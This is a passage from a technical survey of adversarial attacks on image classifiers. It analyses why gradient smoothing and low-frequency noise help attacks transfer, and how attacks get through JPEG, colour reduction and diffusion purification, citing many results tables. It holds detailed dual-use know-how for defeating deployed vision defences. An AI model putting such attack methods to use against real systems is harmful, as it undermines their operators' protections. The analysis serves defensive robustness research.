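Smoothing may improve transfer for the same two reasons as the mask. The defended target may be insensitive to high-frequency patterns or remove them, in which case the gain should vanish when the target is undefended. Alternatively, the high-frequency part of the gradient may be specific to the source network, in which case the gain should appear against any other network.

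### A blurred gradient in the 2018 contest

The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) of 2018 repeated the 2017 contest with an $L_\infty$ budget of 32/255 and a fifth of the time per image. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, describe the entries that won both attack tracks. Only the targeted entry used smoothing. It took the momentum iterative method and passed each gradient through a Gaussian filter, which replaces every value with a weighted average of its neighbors. (The untargeted entry was a network trained to produce perturbations directly.)

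The tests used perturbations computed in 10 steps on five networks at once: an ordinary Inception-v3 and four adversarially trained networks, including the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2. The table gives targeted success rates.

| Target | No filter | Filter | Filter and random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-trained network (one of the sources) | 87.4% | 82.4% | 72.7% |
| 2017 winner, trained denoisers | 0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
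| 2017 second place, resizing and padding | 0.05% | 45.3% | 58.4% |
| NasNet, undefended | 0.12% | 29.6% | 45.9% |
| Two most significant bits only | 0% | 0.04% | 0.15% |

NasNet is the only target in the first four rows that shares no network with the sources. The second-place defense contains one of the source networks, and the winning defense contains two. Since NasNet has no defense, its rise from 0.12% to 29.6% can't come from a defense that ignores high-frequency patterns. The source networks are a better explanation, because four of the five had undergone adversarial training, which can leave a network with misleading gradients.

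The last row shows a defense that Sharma, Le and Alzantot built themselves. It keeps only the two most significant bits of each pixel value and passes the result to five adversarially trained networks. It stopped the smoothed attack almost completely, so smooth perturbations do not get through every cleaning step.

Without the filter, the attack succeeded on only 0.5% of images against NasNet, even after 1,000 steps. Another unfiltered attack, which randomly resized the image at every step, reached 72% against NasNet and 69% against the 2017 winner in the same number of steps. Blurring was therefore a fast way to get targeted transfer, but not the only way. Sharma, Le and Alzantot wrote that they did not understand why blurring worked so well.

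### A reward for smooth perturbations

Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), left the gradient alone and added two terms to the loss that the attack maximizes:

$$J(x+\delta,y)+\lambda\,D(x,\,x+\delta)+\eta\sum_i \lvert R_i(\delta)\rvert$$

$D$ measures how far the perturbation moves the source network's intermediate responses, and $R_i(\delta)$ is the average of the perturbation over the 3 by 3 block around pixel $i$. If neighboring changes cancel, the last term is close to zero. In one dimension, with blocks of three pixels and zeros beyond the edges, the slow row (+4, +4, −4, −4) scores 8 and the fast row (+4, −4, +4, −4) scores 2.7.

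The attacks used a budget of 16/255 and five steps. The defended targets were four Inception networks with adversarial training, two of them with the ensemble version. With an ordinary Inception-v3 as the source, the plain iterative attack left these networks with 82% to 94% accuracy, the momentum attack with 74% to 91%, and the attack with the new loss with 53% to 69%. With an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source, however, the momentum attack did more damage than the new one on three of the four targets.

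In Zhou and colleagues' ablation, adding only the smoothness term lowered accuracy on all four adversarially trained networks but raised it slightly on two undefended ones, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. This contradicts their expectation that smoothness would help the attack against any network because convolutional layers average away fast patterns before the output. The source and the attack were the same in each case, so the difference must come from the targets.

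### Averaging over shifted images

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, found that maps of the image regions driving a prediction looked alike for ordinary networks but different for defended ones. They reasoned that a perturbation fitted to one image depends too closely on the regions the source network uses, so they proposed fitting it to many shifted copies of the image.

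Let $T_{ij}$ shift an image by $i$ and $j$ pixels, up to $k$ in each direction, and let $w_{ij}$ be weights that sum to 1. The attack maximizes the weighted loss over all the copies. Moving a gradient from a shifted copy back to the original pixels takes the opposite shift, so

$$\nabla_x\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,J(T_{ij}(x),y)=\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla J\big|_{T_{ij}(x)}\big)\approx\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla J\big|_{x}\big)=W*\nabla_x J(x,y)$$

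The approximation replaces the gradient at each shifted copy with the gradient at the original image. The result is a weighted sum of shifted versions of one gradient, which is a convolution of that gradient with a kernel $W$ made of the weights. For $k = 7$, the attacker computes one gradient instead of 225.

A convolution with symmetric weights multiplies a wave of frequency $f$, in cycles per pixel, by

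$$\widehat{W}(f)=\sum_i w_i\cos(2\pi f i)$$

along each axis. For slow waves every cosine is near 1 and the wave passes. For fast ones, positive and negative terms cancel, so the kernel is a low-pass filter. Weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 turn the gradient row (5, −1, 1, −5) from the previous section into (2.25, 1, −1, −2.25), whose sign step is the slow pattern (+4, +4, −4, −4), the same as with the mask.

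The convolution is better understood as a smoothing filter than as a shortcut for averaging gradients over shifted images. Dong and colleagues justify the shortcut by translation invariance, showing that the loss barely changes when they shift images by up to 10 pixels. But if shifts left the loss exactly unchanged, the gradient would shift with the image. Shifting each gradient back would then return the original gradient, so averaging them would not smooth it.

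Most of the experiments used a 15 by 15 pixel Gaussian kernel. The description of its width fits two values, but with either, the kernel halves the amplitude of a wave at a frequency somewhere between 30 and 50 out of 299. At 128, where the mask in the previous section cuts off, it passes only about 1%. The sign step then restores some of the high-frequency components, as it does with the mask.

The attacks target eight defenses at 16/255, using perturbations computed only on ordinary networks. Three are networks with ensemble adversarial training, and three are the top entries from 2017. The other two clean the image, one with JPEG compression and one with total variation minimization, which rebuilds a smoother image. Each table cell gives the untargeted success rate without and with the kernel, and the last column adds random resizing to the momentum attack.

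| Defense | Inception-v3 source | Four sources | Four sources, random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ensemble of 3 | 20.5% → 35.8% | 50.5% → 76.4% | 66.0% → 84.8% |
| Inception-v3, ensemble of 4 | 17.4% → 35.1% | 48.3% → 74.4% | 63.3% → 82.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble | 9.5% → 25.8% | 32.8% → 69.6% | 45.9% → 78.0% |
| 2017 first place, trained denoisers | 6.9% → 25.7% | 38.6% → 73.3% | 57.7% → 82.6% |
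| 2017 second place, resizing and padding | 8.7% → 23.9% | 32.8% → 68.3% | 51.7% → 81.4% |
| 2017 third place, shear, shift, zoom, rotation | 12.9% → 26.7% | 43.9% → 71.4% | 63.7% → 83.1% |
| JPEG compression | 20.3% → 28.2% | 67.7% → 77.2% | 82.5% → 83.4% |
| Total variation minimization | 19.4% → 34.9% | 50.1% → 72.1% | 64.1% → 79.8% |

The strongest version averages 82%, compared with 62% without the kernel. The gain is smallest against JPEG compression in every column, although JPEG discards mainly high-frequency components. If the kernel helped mainly by letting perturbations survive this kind of filtering, the gain against JPEG should have been among the largest.

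Dong and colleagues repeated the tests with an $L_2$ budget equal to a typical change of 10/255 per value. For one-step attacks from four sources, the kernel raised the average success rate from 21% to 36% under the $L_\infty$ budget, but only from 21% to 22% under the $L_2$ budget. With ten momentum steps, the gain was 27 points under $L_\infty$ and 17 under $L_2$. The sign step in an $L_\infty$ attack changes a pixel with a tiny, noisy gradient as much as any other, whereas an $L_2$ attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Part of the kernel's benefit therefore seems to come from reducing noise in the gradient before the sign step amplifies it.

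The unfiltered one-step attack fooled the trained denoisers on 4.9% of images under the $L_\infty$ budget and 18.1% under the $L_2$ budget, although the $L_2$ attack makes smaller changes on average. The kernel raised the $L_\infty$ rate to 29.9% and lowered the $L_2$ rate to 17.1%. Liao and colleagues had trained the denoisers on $L_\infty$ attacks, so a perturbation may get past them just by differing from those attacks, whether or not it is smooth.

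### Targeted perturbations from a trained generator

Wang, Shi and Wang (2023), in *LFAA*, whose title is short for Low-Frequency Adversarial Attack, trained a network $G$ to produce targeted perturbations. For an image $x$ and target class $c$, the attacked image is

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(G(x,c)+W*x\big)$$

LFAA blurs the image rather than the perturbation. Before clipping, the total change is $G(x,c)-(x-W*x)$, so the attack removes the image's fine detail and adds the generator's output, which can contain any frequency. Wang, Shi and Wang want the generator to supply the texture of the target class, which is largely high-frequency. Despite its name, LFAA therefore does not restrict its perturbation to low frequencies, and its success is only indirect evidence about attacks that do.

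The LFAA generator was trained against an ordinary ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. LFAA was compared with C-GSP, an earlier attack that uses the same generator architecture but does not blur the image. The figures are targeted success rates.

| Target | C-GSP | LFAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 first place, trained denoisers | 62.0% | 68.6% |
| NRP, a later learned purifier | 13.2% | 10.1% |
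| 2017 second place, resizing and padding | 38.3% | 57.5% |
| 2017 third place | 37.1% | 57.1% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 23.5% | 18.2% |

LFAA fooled one learned denoiser, the 2017 winner, more often than it fooled an ensemble-trained network with no cleaning step. The other learned denoiser, NRP, stopped about nine attacks in ten. Blurring the image helped the attack most against the random transformations and made it slightly less effective against NRP and the ensemble-trained network.

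Wang, Shi and Wang also ran Dong and colleagues' attack as a targeted baseline. When transferred from the same ResNet-50 to five undefended networks, it succeeded on 0.4% to 1.3% of images, compared with 0.1% to 0.4% for plain momentum. The CAAD entry had reached 30% on an undefended network, but it used twice the budget and mostly adversarially trained source networks. Smoothing the gradient of a single ordinary network is evidently not enough to make targeted attacks transfer.

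### Stronger adversarial training in the target

None of the adversarially trained targets discussed so far were trained with PGD, and some recent work still uses the same targets. In *TESSER*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) computed perturbations on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They slightly blurred the attacked image at every step, which also filters the gradient. At 16/255, the attack succeeded against adversarially trained convolutional networks on 53.55% of images, but these networks were again Inception models of the 2017 generation. This rate also reflects a second technique, which rescales gradients according to how important each patch appears.

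In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) used newer targets from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by accuracy under strong white-box attacks. Ensemble adversarial training fails against such attacks, so these networks resemble those of Mądry and colleagues much more than those of Tramèr and colleagues. Some add further defenses, such as suppressing weak internal responses. Kouni and colleagues computed perturbations on one network and tested them on the others, with budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They compared AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel-space attacks, with Fourier PGD, which masks some of the image's frequencies when it computes the gradient.

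| Source and target networks | AutoAttack | Fourier PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, RobustBench | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, RobustBench | 44.4% | 46.0% |

On robust networks, the frequency-based attack gained between one and two points, far less than the 20 to 40 points that smoothing gained on some ensemble-trained targets. If the success rates include images that the networks misclassify without any attack, they overstate the attacks' effects. Fourier PGD is not strictly a low-frequency attack, so a stronger low-pass filter might do better. In *RobustBlack* (2024), for instance, Dong and colleagues' kernel beat plain momentum, though both had low success rates.

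Kouni and colleagues' own attack reached 63.4% and 85.1% on the RobustBench networks, but under a different budget. It draws perturbations from an ellipsoid with the same volume as the $L_\infty$ cube, which in about 150,000 dimensions allows much larger changes along the ellipsoid's long axes. The attack also does not favor low frequencies, so its results don't show whether smoothing helps.

### Quirks of the source or sensitivity of the target

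Zhou and colleagues' ablation gives the cleanest test of the target explanation by varying the target while keeping the source fixed. Smoothing helped on every adversarially trained network but not on every undefended one. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, provide stronger evidence against a general source effect. In attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 on eight undefended networks at 16/255, momentum had an average success rate of 63.7%, compared with 53.5% for Dong and colleagues' smoothed attack. Adding *Season*'s method, which separates the gradient into slow and fast parts and uses both, raised the smoothed attack's rate to 69.0%. The fast parts of an ordinary network's gradient therefore help fool other ordinary networks and are not just quirks of the source.

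Kernel size complicates this. For undefended targets, Dong and colleagues switched to a smaller 7-by-7-pixel kernel, which helped. With momentum and an Inception-v3 source, the gains ranged from 1.5 points on Inception-ResNet-v2 to 13 on the older VGG-16. Mild smoothing may remove some source-specific noise without removing much useful detail.

Testing the source explanation requires keeping the target fixed and changing the source, as Sharma and colleagues did in their 2019 mask experiments. Against undefended NasNet, the mask made perturbations from adversarially trained sources more effective and those from ordinary sources slightly less effective. The CAAD result on NasNet is consistent with this. Both explanations seem to be right, but for different pairs of networks. Filtering repairs the gradients of sources trained on one-step attacks, and directs perturbations from ordinary sources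 toward frequencies that defended targets still respond to.

Testing whether smoothing helps against a cleaning step requires the same classifier as source and target, so that smoothing cannot help by removing quirks of the source. The mask's large gain against the D1 denoiser came from such a test. But a low-pass filter does not help against every cleaning step. In *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021), perturbations made on a ResNet-v2-101 were tested on a similar ResNet-v2-50 behind several input transformations, and they transferred worse with Dong and colleagues' kernel than with the plain one-step attack. The proposed reason is that the two networks already relied on similar image regions, so smoothing weakened the perturbations without any benefit.

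Kouni and colleagues used robust networks as both source and target. If the gradients of such sources are already mostly low-frequency, a filter has little to remove, and the small gain they found would be expected under both explanations. A test that could distinguish the explanations for PGD-trained targets would generate attacks on an ordinary source network, with and without the same kernel, and transfer them to a robust ImageNet network.

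## Query attacks through JPEG compression and other input transformations

A query attack needs no source network, so if smooth noise still helps, the quirks of a source network cannot explain why. The images it tests also pass through the whole system, including any cleaning step.

### The boundary attack, step by step

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the boundary attack, which starts from random noise or, in a targeted attack, from a photograph of the target class. Let $x$ be the original image, $z$ the current one and $D$ the distance between them. Each round has three steps:

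$$u = z+\delta D\,\frac{\eta}{\lVert\eta\rVert_2},\qquad v = x + D\,\frac{u-x}{\lVert u-x\rVert_2},\qquad z' = x+(1-c)(v-x)$$

The attacker first adds Gaussian noise $\eta$, scaled to a fraction $\delta$ of the current distance $D$ from the original image, then projects the result back onto the sphere of radius $D$ around the original, so the move is sideways. Next, the attacker moves a fraction $c$ of the way toward the original to get $z'$. If the label is still wrong, $z'$ replaces $z$. Otherwise, the attacker draws new noise. With $c = 0.01$, halving the distance takes 69 accepted rounds, and every rejected round uses queries without making progress.

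The original version also checks the label after the sideways move. Close to a nearly flat decision boundary, about half of these moves should leave the image with the wrong label. The attacker shrinks $\delta$ if far fewer do and enlarges it if half or more do. A similar rule adjusts $c$, and the attack has converged once $c$ reaches zero.

On a ResNet-50, the attack took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge, measured on 20 images. The final perturbations were about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, and Brendel and colleagues note that an attacker who only wants an imperceptible change can stop much earlier. The attack also worked on networks with defensive distillation, which hides the gradient and had made the fast gradient sign method fail. Misleading gradients, which complicate the results of the frequency-mask experiments, therefore matter much less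 for this attack.

### Smooth noise and the choice of cut-off

Guo and colleagues draw $\eta$ from the low-frequency subspace instead. The cut-off can be a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth or a thirty-second of the image's side length. The attacker tries all four in parallel and drops the less successful half every 500 rounds until one remains.

They choose the cut-off separately for each image because no single value worked best throughout the attack. Wide bands made fast progress for about 2,500 rounds and then stalled, while narrow bands started slowly but ended with images closer to the original. A band can also be too narrow to contain any small adversarial perturbation. When Guo and colleagues restricted a white-box attack to the 2,352 lowest-frequency dimensions, it still fooled the network on every image, but the mean squared change was 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack. With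 588 dimensions it succeeded on 95.5% of images, and with 147 on 56%.

The low-frequency attack needed fewer queries on the undefended ResNet-50 (a median of 1,128 against 4,020) both because of its low frequency and because it kept $\delta$ fixed at a large value, 0.2.

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018), an independent study, provides a cleaner comparison, using the same step-size rule for ordinary noise and Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics. Its targeted attacks on an undefended Inception-v3 counted as successful once the $L_2$ distance fell below 25.89, a typical change of 13/255 per value. Ordinary noise reached a 33% success rate after 15,000 queries, while Perlin noise reached 31% after 5,000 and 57% after 15,000. Perlin noise therefore needed slightly more than a third as many queries to reach 33%.

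### JPEG compression and 3-bit color

Guo and colleagues then transformed each input before it reached the ResNet-50, using either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a reduction to 3 bits of color depth, which leaves eight levels per channel. They attacked 1,000 images that the network still classified correctly after the transformation, with a limit of 30,000 queries per image. The attacker did not know which transformation was used.

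The full-space attack made no progress against either one. The low-frequency attack reduced the average mean squared error to about 0.001, the success threshold, but needed all 30,000 queries.

The transformations therefore still make the low-frequency attacker use many more queries. The 30,000 figure and the undefended median of 1,128 measure different things, so their ratio of about 27 is not a reliable estimate of the increase. The median is the point at which half of the images have individually reached the threshold, while the average error also depends on how far the hardest images are from it. If nine images have an error of 0.0001 and a tenth has 0.0091, the average is 0.001, although the nine may have passed the threshold thousands of queries earlier.

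A better comparison is the undefended average of 2,926 queries, which was for a stricter $L_2$ target of 6.98 instead of 12.27. By that comparison, the transformations appear to have raised the number of queries about tenfold or more. This estimate is rough because averaging squared errors gives more weight to the hardest images than averaging distances does. The low-frequency attack's query advantage against JPEG compression cannot be calculated, since the full-space attack never reached the target.

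The JPEG result fits the expectation that denoising steps preserve low frequencies. As *Countering Adversarial Examples* explains, JPEG applies the DCT to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds the coefficients, coarsely for high frequencies and finely for low ones. But reducing color depth stopped the full-space attack as completely as JPEG did, even though it rounds each pixel separately and doesn't preserve low frequencies better than high ones.

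Another explanation is the size of the trial steps. At quality 75, standard JPEG quantization rounds a block's average-brightness coefficient to multiples of 8 and its highest-frequency coefficient to multiples of 50. At the success threshold, the current image is about 3,130 brightness levels from the original in $L_2$ distance. The table shows how much one round of noise changes a typical coefficient at that distance, ignoring JPEG's color conversion.

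| Noise | Step size $\delta$ | Typical change per coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 0.01, the original default | 0.08 |
| All frequencies | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 2,352 slowest dimensions | 0.2 | 13 |

Only the change in the last row exceeds the smallest of these rounding steps. Most of that noise falls on the block averages, and a 224-pixel color image also has 2,352 of those. Smoothness and the large fixed step both help the noise survive rounding, but Guo and colleagues did not test the full-space attack with $\delta$ fixed at 0.2.

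Reducing color depth is different. With 3 bits, the levels are about 36 brightness steps apart, and noise with $\delta$ = 0.2 changes a typical pixel by 1.6 steps whether or not the noise is smooth. Smooth noise probably helps because neighboring pixels move in the same direction, so the few that cross a rounding threshold add up to a faint version of the intended pattern.

### Attacks that account for the rounding

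*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) argues that most preprocessing steps make a system insensitive to some changes in the input. Many nearby trial images then become the same image before they reach the classifier, so the attacker wastes queries on differences that preprocessing has removed. On this view, the remedy is for the attack to account for the preprocessing, whether or not it also limits the frequencies of its perturbations.

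Their attacker first identifies the preprocessing step. It finds two images that differ by one brightness step in one pixel but get different labels, then changes both in ways that a guessed preprocessor would erase. If both images keep their original labels through repeated trials, the guess is very probably right. Identifying a JPEG quality setting between 50 and 100 took 70 queries on average.

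The attacker then estimates the best direction from the changes that survive. With $t$ for the preprocessor, $u_b$ for a random direction and $\alpha$ for the trial step, the surviving direction is

$$u'_b=\frac{t(x+\alpha u_b)-t(x)}{\lVert t(x+\alpha u_b)-t(x)\rVert_2}$$

where $x$ is now the current image. The attacker averages the $u'_b$, counting each as positive if the trial image received the wanted label and negative if not, and carries the estimate back through a differentiable approximation of $t$. Finally, the attacker searches for the image closest to the original that still gets the wanted label.

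Sitawarin and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-18 with 1,000 images and 5,000 queries each. The next table gives average $L_2$ distances for untargeted HopSkipJump, a successor to the boundary attack that searches all frequencies. Smaller distances mean a stronger attack. (The first row comes from a test with cropping, which the attacker could bypass completely.)

| Preprocessing | Default step size | Tuned step size | Tuned and accounting for preprocessing |
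|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 3.6 | – |
| 8-bit color | 29.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 4-bit color | 32.3 | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 29.6 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The 8-bit row is the most informative because rounding pixels to whole brightness steps stalled the default attack almost as badly as JPEG did. This rounding is far too slight to count as a denoising defense, and every common image file stores its pixels this way. A larger step size solved most of the problem, although it had made almost no difference without preprocessing. With the larger step, the attack also got below 12.27 on average behind JPEG, without limiting its frequencies or accounting for the compression. The attack and network differ from those of Guo and colleagues, but the result shows that a full-space attack can make progress through JPEG.

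Sitawarin and colleagues also tested the effect of smooth noise separately from the effect of knowing the preprocessor. They used *QEBA* (2020), an attack that can draw its noise on a small grid and enlarge it to the full image. Enlarging makes the noise smooth, and *QEBA* reports that this works about as well as drawing noise from low DCT frequencies. The distances below are for targeted attacks with the best grid size in each case.

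| Preprocessing | Attacker accounts for it | Full-space noise | Smooth noise | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.5 | 19.6 | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | no | 64.9 | 52.7 | 19% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | yes | 28.3 | 21.0 | 26% |
| 4-bit color | no | 71.8 | 56.4 | 21% |
| 4-bit color | yes | 33.6 | 28.8 | 14% |

Smooth noise reduced the distance in every row, but it helped most without preprocessing, which suggests that getting through JPEG is not its main benefit. Accounting for JPEG helped much more, bringing the full-space attack back to about its undefended distance. More queries did not make up for ignoring the preprocessor. With JPEG, the distances leveled off after about 10,000 queries, and the attack that ignored the compression remained about 2.5 times farther from the original image, even at its best grid size.

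An attack without a frequency limit may still use mostly low frequencies. JPEG sets many of the high-frequency components in an ordinary photograph to zero, so the changes that remain after compression are probably smoother than the noise the attacker drew. Sitawarin and colleagues do not report the frequencies of their perturbations. The 4-bit results are more convincing evidence that the improvement does not depend on low frequencies, because rounding each pixel separately does not favor them, and accounting for the rounding still cut the full-space distance by more than half.

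They also tested SwinIR, a learned denoiser, on images 128 pixels wide. HopSkipJump reached an average distance of 24.4 when it ignored the denoiser and 10.5 when it accounted for the denoiser. These distances correspond to typical changes of about 28/255 and 12/255 per value. Scaling-aware sampling, which they adapted from *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, did worse than both, with a distance of 55.0. It had worked well in untargeted attacks through JPEG compression, so an attack that accounts for one kind of preprocessing may not carry over to another.

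These results make JPEG and reduced color depth look like weak defenses against an attacker who accounts for them, with or without smooth noise. They can still stop an attacker who doesn't. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that locate where to click on a screenshot. JPEG at quality 75 cut the success rate of untargeted attacks on one model from 75% to below 21%, but *MissClick* cautions that this does not show robustness to an attack optimized through the compression.

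### Tests on Google Cloud Vision

Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of concepts for an image. They defined success as replacing the top concept with one that had not been on the list, at a mean squared error of at most 0.001. On their example image, the low-frequency attack changed the top concept from "dog breed" to "close-up". Its perturbation was already fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries, while the full-space attack had not found a small enough perturbation after 8,000 queries.

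This is weak evidence about denoising because it describes a single image, and nobody outside Google knew what preprocessing the service applied. "Close-up" may be a fair description of a photograph of a dog. The full-space attack could also have failed because of 8-bit rounding, which stalled the default HopSkipJump attack on a network with no other preprocessing.

A larger test was less favorable to the low-frequency boundary attack. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) tried to remove the top three concepts from 50 images, with 5,000 queries per image. The boundary attack succeeded on 25%, and their new attack, SimBA, on about 70%. SimBA had more information because it adds or subtracts one direction at a time and keeps the change if the service's confidence falls. They call the low-frequency version SimBA-DCT everywhere else, so the 70% is apparently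 for the version that changes single pixels. If so, confidence scores helped more on this service than restricting the attack to low frequencies.

Brunner and colleagues also show individual successes, including a person labeled as a bear after 346 queries, though the perturbation was still visible. Later attacks needed fewer queries. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) removed the top three concepts from 84% of 50 images, with an average of 314 queries per success. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 other networks to guide the search and changed the top label on 91% of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries. The success criteria differ, but low-frequency noise is not the only way to attack this service with few queries.

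### Smooth noise against the 2018 challenge defenses

Brunner and colleagues expected smooth noise to survive cleaning better than ordinary noise because of the winning defenses of 2017. They tested this on defended networks in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Attackers had 1,000 queries for each 64×64-pixel image, and the organizers scored them by the median $L_2$ distance over 200 images and the five best defenses at the time.

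| Attack | Ordinary noise | Perlin noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, untargeted | 11.15 | 4.28 |
| Boundary attack, targeted | 20.2 | 15.1 |

Random guessing samples points at a given distance from the original image and shortens that distance whenever the classifier mislabels one. With Perlin noise, even this crude method placed in the top ten of the untargeted track. Adding gradients from two public networks, one of them adversarially trained, to the boundary attack further reduced the distance to 9.5. The resulting attack took second place in the targeted track.

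These gains probably came from smooth noise being better at fooling the networks themselves, not from its passing through a denoiser. Other teams told Brunner and colleagues that most of the winning models used variants of ensemble adversarial training and that denoisers were absent. In the frequency-mask experiments, smooth noise was also better at fooling an ensemble-trained network on full-size images.

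The challenge results do not show how adversarial training changes the query advantage. They compare distances after a fixed number of queries, and Brunner and colleagues ran no matching test on an undefended network with 64-pixel images. Ensemble adversarial training may also leave low frequencies less protected than PGD training does. Guo and colleagues measured their two- to fourfold query savings only on networks without adversarial training.

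## Low-frequency attacks on diffusion purification

Most current research on cleaning inputs uses diffusion purification. Like JPEG compression, it should preserve coarse structure better than fine detail. Unlike JPEG, it adds random noise, so the same input gives a different output each time.

### How purification treats coarse and fine patterns

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove Gaussian noise from images. The purifier first mixes the input $x$ with fresh noise $\epsilon$,

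$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the time $t$ rises from 0 to 1. The model then removes the noise in many small steps, usually adding a little new noise at each one, and the classifier labels the result. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, goes up to $t$ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet. A variant called GDMP also pulls the image toward the original input at every step to preserve its content.

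With the standard noise schedule, diffusing an image to $t$ = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 43/255 relative to the image, more than five times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255. Because the DCT preserves length, the noise has the same standard deviation in every coefficient. But photographs have larger coefficients at low frequencies than at high ones, so the noise obscures fine detail first.

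Suppose that a slow coefficient has a standard deviation of 400 across photographs and a fast one 10. If both are Gaussian with mean zero, the best estimate of the original coefficient is the noisy one multiplied by

$$\frac{S}{S+N}$$

where $S$ is the variance of the image coefficient and $N$ the variance of the noise. This factor is 99% for the slow coefficient and 5% for the fast one. A perturbation that adds 60 to each would come out as 59 and 3.

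The difference between low and high frequencies comes from the model, which has learned how little fine detail photographs contain. The noise does not contribute to it, since it hides any two perturbations of equal $L_2$ length equally well. Real diffusion models are more flexible than this formula because they can keep sharp edges and generate new detail, so the calculation indicates a tendency rather than a cut-off frequency.

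Purification may work mainly because its randomness hides the best attack direction, rather than because it removes perturbations. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* by giving the attacker advance knowledge of the random noise. A purifier that adds noise only at the start lost almost all its robustness on CIFAR-10. One that also adds noise while rebuilding the image kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew that noise too. An attacker who does not know the noise can average the gradient over several purifications. Averaging over ten instead of one lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 69.0% to 56.0%.

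### Correct gradients and majority votes

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that earlier tests overstated the robustness of purifiers because the tests used faulty gradients and judged each attack by a single purification.

DiffPure runs its network 100 times per CIFAR-10 image, and storing everything needed to compute the gradient would take too much memory. Attackers therefore store only the image after each step and recompute the rest during the backward pass. Kassis and colleagues found several errors in earlier versions of this method. In one, rounding made the time values differ slightly between the forward and backward passes. On a test image, this produced an error as large as the gradient at DiffPure's normal setting. GDMP uses the input to guide each step, and earlier attacks on it also ignored this influence when computing the gradient.

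How much the corrections help depends on which earlier attack they are compared with. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with accuracy measured on a single purification, the corrected attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.1%, compared with 70.6% in DiffPure's original evaluation. Two other attacks had already reduced it to 46.9% and 48.3%, but with up to ten times as many optimization steps. Under a majority vote over ten purifications, accuracy was 43.8% with the best earlier gradient approximation and 39.5% with the correct gradient.

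The gradient corrections mattered most for purifiers that use guidance. One such purifier, MimicDiffusion, builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its designers reported 92.7% accuracy, but Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and reduced it to 25.8% under a majority vote.

One proposed improvement is to purify each image several times and take a majority vote over the predicted labels. If a system classifies an image after only one purification, an attacker can resubmit the same image until the random noise produces a wrong label. The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 with correct gradients for WideResNet-70-16, a large CIFAR-10 network.

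| Decision rule | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds if any of 10 purifications fails | 17.2% | 7.0% |
| Majority of 10 | 39.5% | 16.8% |
| Majority of 128 | 47.7% | 32.8% |

A vote over 128 purifications preserves much of the classifier's accuracy even when the attacker has correct gradients. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a vote over eight purifications, accuracy was between 29.7% and 32.8%.

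Kassis and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why gradient attacks work on purifiers. The gradient passes through the diffusion model, so the attacker can steer what the model generates without having to find a perturbation that survives purification unchanged. The theorem applies to perturbations of any frequency, so it does not by itself imply that low-frequency ones work better.

### Learned filters and a perceptual limit

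Kassis and colleagues attribute the accuracy that remains under voting to the purifier's randomness. In their view, noise easily masks large changes to individual pixels, while coordinated changes across neighboring pixels are more likely to survive most random draws. They produced such changes by adapting UnMarker, an attack by Kassis and Hengartner that removes the hidden watermarks used to identify AI-generated images.

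The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image and passes the sum through a chain of filters. Each filter replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and every pixel has its own set, which the attacker optimizes together with $\delta$. To preserve edges, the filters give less weight to neighbors whose color in the original image is very different from the pixel's own. For CIFAR-10, the chain has four filters between 3 and 7 pixels wide. At the start of the optimization, the filters leave the image unchanged.

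Writing $F_\theta$ for the whole chain, the attacker solves

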